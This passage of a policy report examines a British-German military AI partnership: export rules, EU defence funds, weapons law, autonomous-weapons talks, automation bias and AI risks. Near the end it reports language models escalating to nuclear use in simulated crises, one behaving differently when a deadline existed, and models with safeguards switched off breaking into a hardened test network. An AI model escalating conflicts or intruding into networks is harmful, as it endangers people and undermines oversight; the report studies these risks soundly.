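Germany has since accepted looser rules with some partners. Under a 2019 agreement with France, which Spain later joined, a government normally objects to a partner's export of a jointly developed weapon only if the sale affects its direct interests or national security. For other weapons, a government generally gives up its say over exports if parts from its companies make up less than 20 per cent of the weapon's value.

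This percentage is hard to calculate for AI. Suppose a British company sells a drone for £50,000 with a recognition model trained mostly on German images. Copying the model onto the drone costs nothing, so Germany's share could be close to zero. But the drone might be worth half as much without the model, which would put the German share far above 20 per cent. The two governments would have to agree in advance how to calculate the share.

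Updates add another difficulty. An export ban doesn't immediately ground aircraft that a customer already has. But a recognition model that receives no new versions may become less useful within months as the enemy changes its camouflage. Germany could therefore keep some influence after a sale, which might reassure its parliament but deter buyers.

In a list of projects published by the German government in July 2025, Britain and Germany promised to "work jointly across Government to promote defence exports". That makes a veto less likely, but exporters would still need a licence. Before any company invests in jointly developed software, the two governments could agree in a separate written arrangement which countries they would both accept as customers.

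### Britain's access to EU defence funds

Leaving the EU limited British companies' ability to compete for EU defence contracts (Breaking Defense, 2025). In May 2025, Britain and the EU concluded a Security and Defence Partnership that "may open the possibility" for Britain to take part in specific EU initiatives, according to a statement by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS, *Security and Defence*, 2025).

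The most important fund is SAFE (Security Action for Europe), which lends up to €150 billion to EU member states. It supports joint investment in arms production, especially where European forces have critical gaps (European Commission, *SAFE*). Britain tried to join on better terms than other non-EU countries, but the talks failed in November 2025 over the entry fee.

A year later Britain was still a third-country supplier, according to Modern Diplomacy's commentary *Britain Has a Seat at Europe's Table* (2026), which called a follow-up scheme, "SAFE 2", the real test. The *Joint Statement of the European Union and the United Kingdom* (Council of the European Union, 2026), issued at the EU-UK summit on 20 November, calls cooperation on security and defence "a shared priority", but its main passage on the subject does not offer Britain access to SAFE.

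As a third country, Britain may supply up to 35 per cent of a product's components by cost. For some technologies, including AI, the supplier must also be able to change the design without restrictions from a country outside the scheme.

Lithuania, for example, will host the German brigade, and it is one of nine countries that asked for new SAFE loans in the autumn of 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *Nine nations seek record defence funding in EU’s Security Action plan* (2026). If it wanted to use a loan to buy the jointly developed software that the brigade uses, the purchase might not qualify because British engineers had done half the work, or because London had a say over changes to the model.

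The simplest way around this would be to put the design team in a German company, but Britain would then have paid for part of a product while Germany got the most valuable jobs and control over the design. A university paper, *Building on the EU UK Relationship* (2025), recommends instead that Britain gain access to the EU funds and work with the EU on AI for detecting threats. This would require the EU as a whole to agree.

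SAFE matters less to the project itself than the long negotiations suggest. Germany has not taken SAFE loans because it can borrow cheaply on its own, so both governments would pay from their national budgets in any case. The fund is also not short of money. According to The Brussels Times' *EU’s €21.3b SAFE loans seek defence upgrades, co-operation with Ukraine* (2026), the Commission offered €21.3 billion in the second round, and the nine countries requested just over €12.1 billion.

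Attitudes among EU members may be softening too. A French attempt to limit Britain's access to SAFE failed in the summer of 2026, according to *FT* (2026), the Russian newspaper Vedomosti's summary of a *Financial Times* report. In July, Britain and the EU also issued a joint statement on British participation in the EU's €90 billion loan to Ukraine. In the UK government's *Joint statement following a meeting between the President of the European Commission*, Starmer and the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, had already called Britain's plan to take part "a major step forward" for relations between the two defence industries.

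### Competing partnerships

Between August and November 2026, Britain announced AI partnerships that include defence with Ukraine, the United States, Germany and Norway. All four partnerships need engineers with security clearance, who are scarce. Ukraine offers data from its war and the United States has much more money, so Britain might give Germany less attention than either.

Britain divides its missile funding among several partners. It plans to spend £770 million over four years on its joint weapon with Germany and £1.4 billion over the same period on Stratus, a missile project with France and Italy, according to the Prime Minister's Office. It is also joining an American and Australian missile programme. Germany has other commitments too, and might choose Sweden rather than Britain for its next fighter.

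Britain's partnerships can support each other if the results of one can be reused in the others. But Britain might agree on a different data format with each partner, and its forces would then have to make all the formats work together.

### The 2,000-kilometre strike weapon

The joint strike weapon is the best measure of how fast this partnership is moving, because the ministers included it in the original agreement and have mentioned it at nearly every meeting since.

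| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | The ministers agree to develop a long-range weapon |
| May 2025 | They announce a range of over 2,000 km |
| March 2026 | They describe a family of stealth cruise missiles and hypersonic weapons for the 2030s |
| July 2026 | Britain sets aside £770 million over four years |
| October 2026 | Luke Pollard and the German state secretary Jens Plötner review the programme |
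| November 2026 | Pistorius reports that consultations with industry are progressing |

The March description comes from the UK government's *UK and Germany meet to advance deep precision strike missile programme*. A hypersonic weapon flies at more than five times the speed of sound, while a stealth cruise missile is slower but hard to detect, so the two designs have little in common. The governments have therefore widened the programme before building anything.

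There are signs of real work. The British money is a firmer commitment than a communiqué, and Langford reports that Rolls-Royce and the missile startup Hypersonica took part in a panel discussion after the October meeting. But neither Langford's account nor reports of the November meeting mention a contract to develop the weapon. In July both countries also joined a wider plan, in which twelve European allies expect to spend $50 billion on long-range weapons over ten years. That plan could bring in more partners and more disputes over who does what.

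Britain published its budget about 21 months after the earlier agreement. At the same pace, the AI project would get its budget in the summer of 2028. Software projects can move faster, though. The British ministry issued the first contracts for Asgard about three months after announcing it, but it didn't need anyone else's approval.

### The GCAP fighter

GCAP, the fighter Britain is developing with Italy and Japan, is further along than the strike weapon, but Germany is not part of it. In October 2026, after FCAS collapsed, Burnham offered Merz a role in GCAP, and officials began talks. On 2 November, Pistorius said time was critical and that he would speak to Italy and Japan within two weeks, according to dpa-AFX's *Pistorius will schnell Klarheit über Kampfjet-Kooperation* (2026).

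The talks soon ran into difficulty. Linnemann's *Kampfjet-Nachfolge* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that Italy's defence minister opposed an equal role for Germany. He wanted to offer it observer status, which Canada already has and which gives a country no part in designing the aircraft. Rome and Tokyo reportedly feared delays and a smaller share of the work for their companies. Italy denied the report and said that observer status would only be a first step towards full membership. Linnemann doubts the denial because both Italy and Japan had reacted coolly to Burnham's offer.

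Germany has its own doubts. An internal defence ministry paper, obtained by *Politico* in October, recommended developing a fighter with Sweden and Spain instead. Ministry officials argued that the three countries have similar military needs and suggested a joint venture between Airbus and Saab. Linnemann notes that someone may have leaked the paper to improve Germany's bargaining position. In late November, Volker Mayer-Lay, who covers the air force for the conservative CDU in the Bundestag, also favoured Sweden and Spain, according to hartpunkt's *Kampfflugzeugentwicklung* (2026).

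GCAP's main advantage is that its partners plan to have it in service in 2035, while a German-Swedish aircraft would not be ready until the early 2040s. Pistorius wants a decision by the end of March 2027 and has stressed that German industry should have a role.

His choice could affect the AI project. A modern fighter needs software that combines data from many sensors and directs the drones flying with it. If Germany joined GCAP as a full partner, British and German engineers would have a shared aircraft to write that software for, and money to do it. If it chose Sweden, some of Germany's AI specialists would probably be busy with that project instead, since Saab and Helsing already work together on Germany's electronic-warfare Eurofighter. The talks with industry on military AI are due at about the same time as the decision, so companies may have to plan their part before they know which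 aircraft Germany will help to build.

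## Which laws and policies limit what they may build?

No treaty bans autonomous weapons as such, and in November 2026 states failed to agree to negotiate one. A joint project would still have to comply with the law of armed conflict, and each government would have to review any new weapon before using it. The two governments describe human control differently. A German parliamentary committee must approve larger German contracts. Laws on civilian AI mostly exempt the armed forces.

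### A strike drone that loses its radio link

The most important rules are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war that Britain and Germany have ratified. These rules apply to every weapon, with or without AI.

Suppose the crew of a strike drone confirms an enemy tank as the target, but jamming cuts the radio link two minutes before impact. The drone can carry on, circle, or turn back, depending on how people programmed it before launch. The legal duties fall on those people and on the commander and crew.

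The principle of distinction allows the drone crew to attack only fighters and military objects. The tank is a military object, but it may drive behind a barn just as the link fails, and a tractor may come out the other side. If the software follows the tractor, the drone will destroy a civilian vehicle. One such mistake is not necessarily a violation, because the crew had good reason to believe they were attacking a tank. It is much harder to excuse if they knew that the software often loses track of vehicles behind buildings and used it in a village anyway. The drone crew also may not attack soldiers who clearly surrender, and software trained to find tanks would probably not detect that soldiers standing on the road beside their tank had their hands up.

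Under the rule of proportionality, an attack on a lawful target is illegal if the expected harm to nearby civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The road was empty when the operator confirmed the tank as a target, but now a bus has stopped behind it. Destroying one tank might justify a small risk to a passer-by, but hardly the deaths of thirty passengers. There is no formula for this, and the answer also depends on what the tank is doing. Software may be able to detect the bus, but weighing the passengers' lives against the tank is a judgement for a person.

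An officer can make part of that judgement before launch, for example by setting the drone to break off if it detects a civilian vehicle within 50 metres of the target. The drone will then abandon some attacks that would have been lawful, and it will still hit the tank if trees hide the bus from its camera.

The third rule, in Article 57, requires attackers to take precautions. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, and must cancel the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. Both countries declared on ratification that "feasible" means what is practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. Without the link, the crew can't see the bus or call the drone back. That alone does not make the attack illegal. Gunners can't recall an artillery shell either, but they check the target before firing, and the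 shell usually lands within a minute or two.

The time since the last human check therefore matters more than the loss of the link. If the crew confirmed the tank ten seconds ago, the drone is much like a shell, but after it has searched by itself for twenty minutes, the crew knows little about what is now on the road. A lorry driving at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 140 metres in ten seconds and nearly 17 kilometres in twenty minutes. A careful commander would limit how long and how far the drone may continue alone, but can do so only if the developers have built in such limits.

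The same rules apply to decision-support systems. An officer who approves a target proposed by software must still take feasible steps to verify it, even if the software is usually reliable.

### Reviewing a weapon that changes with updates

Article 36 of the same protocol requires a country to review a new weapon before adopting it, to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The duty already applies during study and development, so lawyers should start the review before the weapon is finished.

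In Britain, military lawyers from all three services carry out legal reviews of weapons at the defence ministry's doctrine centre, according to the ministry's 2016 description. In Germany, a steering group in the defence ministry is responsible for the reviews under a 2016 regulation. Neither country has to accept the other's review, so a jointly developed weapon would need one from each. Neither has to publish its reviews.

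Lawyers reviewing an ordinary shell ask whether a treaty bans that type of shell, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether soldiers can aim it accurately enough to spare civilians. Their answers remain valid as long as the design stays the same.

A trained model is different because an update can change the answer to the last question. If a new version of a drone's recognition software mistakes some combine harvesters for tanks, an attack in farmland becomes riskier for civilians, even though the drone and its warhead have not changed. The lawyers would learn of this only if someone thought to test the software on harvesters and the lawyers saw the results.

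A full review of every monthly update would probably overwhelm a small legal team. The two countries could instead approve the weapon within stated limits, such as a maximum rate of false alarms, a list of permitted target types and the landscapes covered by the tests. An update that stayed within these limits would need only a short check. One that added a new target type or changed what the drone does after losing its link would need another full legal review. Both legal teams could use the same test file and still reach their conclusions separately.

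It is less clear whether software that only labels vehicles on an analyst's screen needs a review. Article 36 covers any new "means or method of warfare", which could include software that selects targets for other weapons. If the same model later goes into a strike drone, it clearly becomes part of a weapon. It would be simplest to involve lawyers from the start, since the British and German armies might use one model in both ways.

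### British and German policy on human control

Britain set out its policy in a defence ministry paper of June 2022, *Ambitious, safe, responsible*. The ministry does not rule out AI in weapons, but requires "context-appropriate human involvement in weapons which identify, select and attack targets". This can mean a person supervising the weapon in real time or setting its operational parameters beforehand, such as the area and the type of target.

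The British government has also said that it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any. That policy is hard to apply because the government has no official definition of such a weapon. In December 2023, a House of Lords committee asked the government to adopt one, but the government declined.

Germany has used stronger language. In its 2021 coalition agreement, the previous government rejected lethal autonomous weapons "entirely removed from human control" (translated from German) and promised to work for an international ban. In a joint paper of 2022, Germany, France and five other European countries proposed banning weapons that operate "completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command" and regulating other weapons with autonomous functions.

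Germany has kept to this approach under Merz. It supported the working paper submitted in November 2025 by Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025), which endorses a two-tier approach and "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Earlier that year, Germany and ten other European countries submitted a paper on the "human element", according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. Britain did not join either paper.

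The two policies differ less in practice than their wording suggests. "Involvement" is weaker than "control", since a person can be involved without being able to stop anything, but the German ban would cover very few weapons. Someone always launches a strike drone and usually decides where it will search, so it is rarely "completely" outside human control. Most of the drones the two armies might build together would fall into the second tier, where the details determine what is allowed.

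A joint project would have to settle those details in its written requirement. The hardest case is a drone whose link is jammed before anyone has confirmed a target. British policy seems to allow it to attack a tank by itself, as long as an officer has limited it to a suitably small area and a short time. The Bundeswehr says its operators decide on attacks, so a German drone would presumably have to fly home.

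The two armies could build both behaviours into one program and let each country choose a setting. That would avoid a dispute, but the developers would have to test both versions, and soldiers in a joint operation would have to know which setting a drone was using. Or the armies could agree that the drone never attacks without a confirmed target. That would be simpler to test and explain, but it would make the drone less useful where jamming is constant, as it often is near the front in Ukraine.

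The two countries would also have to agree on how long a confirmation stays valid. For example, they could set a limit of thirty seconds for moving vehicles and five minutes for parked ones, which engineers could implement and lawyers could check. Neither country's published policy contains such figures.

### The UN expert group

Most of the international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols restrict particular weapons, such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so any party can block a proposal. They last adopted a protocol in 2003.

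The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. In 2023 they told a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to write elements of a possible instrument "without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). This meant the experts were to draft the content before anyone decided whether it would be binding. The group's Dutch chair presented successive drafts, known as the rolling text.

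The GGE on LAWS's December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) as a combination of weapons and technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. The jammed drone would fit this description only if it searched for a tank itself.

In September 2025, 42 states, including Germany but not Britain, declared that the draft was good enough to start negotiations. Article 36, a British campaign group named after the article on weapons reviews, sharply criticises Britain's decision in *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*. The group notes that ministers kept calling the CCW the best forum for the subject. It believes Britain helped lead a statement to that effect in May 2025 mainly to stop the talks from moving to the UN in New York.

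Article 36 campaigns for a treaty, so its account of British motives is not neutral. Ministers described their approach as "working constructively and proactively" on the expert group's task. Britain made at least five statements at the March 2026 session, according to Automated Decision Research, but taking part does not show that it wants negotiations.

Support for the draft grew to 76 states by early September 2026, 70 of them parties to the convention. On 5 September the group agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to New Vision's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

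### Votes in the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly has voted on the subject every year since 2023. Its resolutions are not binding, but no single country can block them. The drafts go first to the First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes all UN members.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstained | Britain and Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee, November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Both for |
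| First Committee, November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Both for |
| General Assembly, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Both for |
| First Committee, October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Neither against |

Computer Weekly lists Russia and India among the opponents in 2023 and China among the abstainers. Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* gives the figures for 2024, and the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) gives those for 2025.

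The 2026 resolution called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". According to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026), the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against it. Britain and Germany therefore did not vote against it, but they may have abstained. Even a vote in favour would have committed them to little, since an "instrument" can be a treaty or a set of voluntary guidelines.

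### The review conference of November 2026

The parties to the CCW met in Geneva from 16 November for their Seventh Review Conference, which had to decide what would follow the expert group's work. Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador, had proposed fifteen days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. Seven countries wanted to finish in 2027.

A clear majority backed negotiations on a binding protocol early in the week. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the supporters then gave way, mostly during the last night:

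1. On Friday afternoon the draft proposed negotiating a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand.
2. Later versions replaced it with an "instrument" containing both binding and non-binding elements.
3. At about two on Saturday morning, the text still included the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both.
4. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

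The expert group will work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and the parties will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, called this a "significant step forward", but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for the law of armed conflict, regretted the result. During the conference, the ICRC had urged states in *Autonomous weapons* (2026) to act immediately to preserve "meaningful human control".

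The critics are closer to right, because Russia or the United States can still prevent a binding result in 2028 even though drafting will continue. The UN Secretary-General and the ICRC's president had also appealed for a binding instrument by the end of 2026, according to UNODA's *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS*, and the new timetable misses that deadline.

A British-German drone programme that began in 2027 would therefore face no new international ban for at least two years. But a drone that entered service around 2030 might still be in use when a ban took effect. If the developers make the drones' time limits and permitted targets adjustable, the armies could probably comply without buying new ones.

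### Would a treaty add anything?

According to Jurist, Russia contends that existing law covers autonomous weapons, and the United States prefers voluntary norms. Britain took a related position in 2023, when it joined the United States, Australia and others in proposing draft articles based on existing law. Under these articles, states would not use autonomous weapons that can't comply with that law.

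There are good arguments for relying on existing law instead of a new ban on autonomous weapons. General rules already prohibit using a drone in a village if its software can't tell a tractor from a tank, and they will also apply to weapons not yet invented. A ban would have to define autonomous weapons, which is hard when a software setting can turn an ordinary strike drone into one, and inspectors could hardly check every drone. A treaty might also bind only careful states. If Russia stayed outside it, British and German soldiers would face weapons they could not use themselves. Some supporters add that a drone that recognises its target can do less damage than a salvo of unguided shells.

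Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons argue that governments wrote the laws of war for human decisions, not automated targeting. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires feasible precautions but does not limit how long a drone may search alone. Each country decides this for itself in a review it usually keeps secret. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) treats the rolling text as a good basis for negotiations and considers negotiations necessary to settle the wording and make the rules binding.

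Since 2021 the ICRC has called for binding rules that would ban autonomous weapons whose effects people can't predict well enough, and those that target people. The rules would limit the targets, area and duration of use of other autonomous weapons, and require that a person be able to intervene. The first ban would add little to existing law, but the second would go well beyond it. The rolling text doesn't include the second ban, and the advocacy group Article 36 considers this its main weakness.

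How many states support a treaty depends on what counts as support. Automated Decision Research counts 130 states that favour a binding instrument in general, while Jurist cites a count of 98 that supported or were open to negotiating one at the conference. In a poll for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, 94 per cent of British respondents supported one.

States that want to go further could negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as they did with landmines. After CCW members failed to agree on a ban, its supporters negotiated the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines, which Britain and Germany joined. That treaty changed what many armies buy, even though the United States and Russia never joined. But Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left it in 2025 because they feared a Russian attack. British and German troops are stationed in two of those countries, so the same fear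 would put pressure on a treaty on autonomous weapons.

Existing law is enough to judge the clear cases, such as a drone that can't recognise its target. A treaty would be most useful for the less clear cases, where two careful governments could reasonably choose different time limits. Britain and Germany could agree on limits for their own project without waiting for a treaty.

### The REAIM summits

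The UN expert group deals only with weapons, but the Cyber Lighthouse may well start with software for networks and data. A second series of talks covers military AI more broadly. The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, or REAIM, and Britain and Germany have supported all three declarations:

| Summit | Declaration | Support |
|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | Nearly 60 countries, including the United States and China |
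| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | About 60 countries, without China |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 of 85 countries present, without the United States or China |

None of the declarations is binding. The last one affirms human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and calls for clear chains of command, risk assessments and thorough testing. A joint project that followed the two countries' own rules would already do most of this. The declarations are still a useful starting point for a common policy, because both governments have accepted the same wording.

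The UN has begun similar discussions. In 2025 the Netherlands presented a resolution with 63 co-sponsors that proposed three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026, according to a UN transcript.

### Exclusions from civilian AI law

The EU's AI Act applies in Germany but not in Britain, and Article 2 excludes systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether a ministry or a private company develops them. Such systems are therefore exempt from the Act's duties on developers of high-risk systems, such as documenting their data and allowing human oversight.

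The word "exclusively" matters to companies that also want civilian customers. The Act would not apply to vehicle-recognition software that a German firm developed for the two armies. But if the firm then sold the same software to a police force or a toll operator, that version would have to meet the Act's requirements for its new use. A firm that hopes for civilian customers should keep records of its training data from the start, even if the armies don't ask for them.

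The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which Britain and the EU signed in September 2024, protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it excludes matters "relating to national defence". A person harmed by a military AI system would have to rely on other law, including the law of armed conflict and, in some situations, the European Convention on Human Rights.

These exclusions leave a larger gap for decision-support software than for weapons. A strike drone needs an Article 36 review, but a program that sorts intelligence reports may need neither that review nor an assessment under civilian AI law. In that case, most of the limits on it would come from the ministries' own rules, such as JSP 936 in Britain, which a ministry can change without parliament's approval.

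### Approval by parliament

The Bundestag has more direct control over purchases than the British Parliament does. The German defence ministry must submit every contract worth more than €25 million to the Bundestag's budget committee before signing it. The committee can reject or delay the purchase, or attach conditions.

Parliament capped spending on the strike drones. Committee members can also ask what a drone does after losing its link, and can withhold approval until they get an answer.

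British MPs, unlike German ones, do not vote on large defence contracts. Parliament approves the defence ministry's total budget each year, and ministers and the Treasury decide on individual contracts. The Defence Committee and the Public Accounts Committee can question officials and publish criticism, but they cannot stop a contract. Neither can the National Audit Office, which examines major projects, often after the ministry has signed.

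Parliament has no formal say over the Trinity House Agreement, which underlies the project, or over its extension to AI. The British government had to lay the Kensington Treaty before Parliament, but that procedure doesn't apply to the Trinity House Agreement because it isn't a treaty.

Small software projects could also go ahead without the German committee's approval. If the two countries split a €40 million program equally through separate national contracts, the German contract would be worth €20 million and would not need approval. For a €60 million program, the German contract would be worth €30 million, and the ministry would have to submit it to the committee.

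## What can go wrong when armed forces rely on such AI?

Software that is usually right can still produce mostly false alarms, and people sometimes accept its mistakes. Language models have escalated readily in simulated nuclear crises, but this is weak evidence of what would happen if officers only asked them for advice. The most pressing risk for Britain and Germany is in cyber operations, because they added AI to a cyber project and the newest models can break into hardened test networks without human help.

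### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a drone films 1,000 vehicles on the roads behind a front, 20 of them military, and its recognition software correctly classifies 95 per cent of each kind. The software flags 19 of the 20 military vehicles as military, but also 49 of the 980 civilian ones. Only 19 of the 68 flagged vehicles, or 28 per cent, are military.

The software is as accurate as its makers promised. The trouble is that civilian vehicles are so common that a small error rate among them produces more alarms than all the military vehicles together. An officer who hears "95 per cent accurate" could easily think that each alarm is 95 per cent likely to be right, but that depends on the traffic:

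| Military vehicles per 1,000 | Accuracy on civilian vehicles | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 95% | 475 | 25 | 95% |
| 20 | 95% | 19 | 49 | 28% |
| 20 | 99% | 19 | 10 | 66% |
| 2 | 95% | 2 | 50 | 4% |

The top row resembles a test range where half the vehicles are tanks. Software that does very well there could be wrong in nearly three out of four alarms on an ordinary road, even if unfamiliar conditions don't make it less accurate.

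Air defence systems have already produced deadly false alarms. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq and killed both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. Coalition aircraft were flying over the area constantly, while the Iraqi air force hardly flew at all, so such an alarm was far more likely to be false than true.

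People who consider false alarms manageable point out that the software is a filter. In the example, an analyst checks 68 vehicles instead of 1,000 and misses one military vehicle. If each check takes 30 seconds, the work takes about half an hour instead of more than eight hours.

A second system can also check the first. If it is equally accurate and makes its mistakes independently, both will flag about 18 military vehicles and two or three civilian ones, so 88 per cent of the remaining alarms will be correct. But two systems trained on similar pictures may well mistake the same combine harvester for a tank. The filter also depends on an analyst to check the alarms, so it doesn't help a drone that acts alone.

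### When people accept wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Checking takes effort, which seems wasted if the software was right the last fifty times. Better software can therefore make the remaining mistakes harder to catch. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a research review which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy.

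The largest experiment on the subject in a military setting, Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including Britain but not Germany. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own forces or the enemy's. They then received advice, which was sometimes wrong, that they believed came from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, was strongest among people who knew a little about AI and weaker among those who knew more.

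These were civilians, and they took part in 2022, when few people had used a chatbot. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier experiment aged 25 or under who had attended university.

In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to tell when the AI was wrong, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of rounds and civilians in 9.0 per cent. These percentages seem low partly because they also count rounds in which the AI was right. After adjusting for differences such as age and sex, the team estimated that when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3 per cent of the time and civilians 18.2 per cent.

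The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, which would make distrust a much bigger problem than blind trust, but that figure is probably too high. The 516 rounds analysed for the cadets are close to the total of about 524 easier rounds in which they should have received AI advice, so the count apparently includes cadets who had already answered correctly and had no reason to change their answer. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate distrust from confidence in a first answer.

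The most useful result for a joint project is that cadets changed their answers more often when they had read that the system had undergone extensive testing. They did so in 8.5 per cent of rounds, compared with 4.6 per cent for cadets who had read that testing was still under way. The description made almost no difference for the civilians.

The West Point result supports the view that training can control automation bias. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), which studied air defence incidents among other cases, recommends better training, design and procedures. But the West Point result doesn't prove that training works. The cadets were also better at the task itself, and they answered three years after the civilians, when AI was more familiar. They took a survey lasting about 12 minutes, without the pressure of combat. Horowitz told Defense One that cadets'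 training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

The experiment also left out another common mistake, overlooking a danger because the software raised no alarm. In the vehicle example, this would mean missing the one tank among 932 unflagged vehicles.

Training also can't correct bad orders. If a headquarters tells its staff to approve the software's proposals unless they find an obvious fault, a well-trained officer may approve a wrong proposal by following that order.

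### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

A staff officer could ask a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to compare possible responses to an attack. If the model tends to favour harsher responses, its advice could escalate the crisis. Even without that tendency, its speed could cause escalation by leaving each side less time to find out whether an incident was an accident.

The most detailed recent test is Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), from King's College London. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in all.

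Each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention, and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time. Occasionally an "accident" replaced a model's choice with a more drastic one, and the opponent did not learn that it was an accident.

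The models used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games and threatened a strategic strike, against the enemy's homeland, in 76 per cent. No model ever chose any of the eight concessions among the 30 options. Nuclear threats made the opponent back down only about a quarter of the time.

All-out nuclear war happened only three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser but still extreme nuclear step, and the accident rule turned it into full war.

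GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when games had a deadline. Without one, it was usually restrained and lost every match against another model. When it knew that the game would end on a certain turn, it used nuclear weapons every time and won six of eight matches. A ministry that tested such a model only in scenarios without deadlines would have thought it safe.

These results have important limits. The game rewarded escalation, because the side that took the more drastic action generally gained territory, and enough territory won the game. There were no human players to compare with the models. Payne cites an earlier study in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, but that study used older models. The models Payne tested are no longer the newest either, and they played only 21 games.

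The strongest objection is that advising is different from commanding. Payne himself writes, "No one proposes that LLMs should make nuclear decisions." An adviser's proposal passes through officers, lawyers and ministers, who can ignore it, and the simulation did not measure how often they would. Payne still considers the simulation relevant because he expects AI to do more of the work around such decisions, including assessing the risk of escalation.

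Horowitz (2026) argues that nuclear states are less likely to use AI in dangerous ways if they are confident that they could strike back after a nuclear attack. Britain probably has this confidence because it keeps its nuclear weapons on submarines that are hard to find. Germany has no nuclear weapons of its own.

A British-German project is therefore unlikely to start a nuclear crisis through a chatbot's advice. A false alarm near the Baltic border is a more plausible danger, especially if software sends it to both armies within seconds and their commanders think they must respond before checking it. Payne's games are only indirect evidence about this danger, but they are a reason to test any advisory model under time pressure and in scenarios that include accidents.

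### AI that breaks into networks

The AI Security Institute, a British government research body, builds simulated company networks to test whether AI can break into them. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reports that two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest network in every completed run. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed in every attempt.

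The network, Zero Energy, took five months to build, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design. Unlike earlier test networks, it had no deliberately planted way in. The figures come from Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
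| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from helping with cyber attacks. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The results therefore do not show that a member of the public could use the released model to break into a real company, let alone a guarded military network.

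After twelve successes in a row, the true failure rate on this network could still be as high as about 22 per cent, but that would matter little to an attacker who can try again for $168.

The speed of progress is more worrying than any single result. A model first completed the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network in April 2026. Eight months later, the best model could enter every harder network the institute had. Britain and Germany plan to put shared secrets into one cloud, and the British ministry's head of digital strategy has called the ministry's current network exceptionally vulnerable.

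British and German defenders could have a model attack a copy of their own cloud first. This helps only if they can repair faults about as fast as the model finds them, which is difficult with old military systems that they can't easily switch off.

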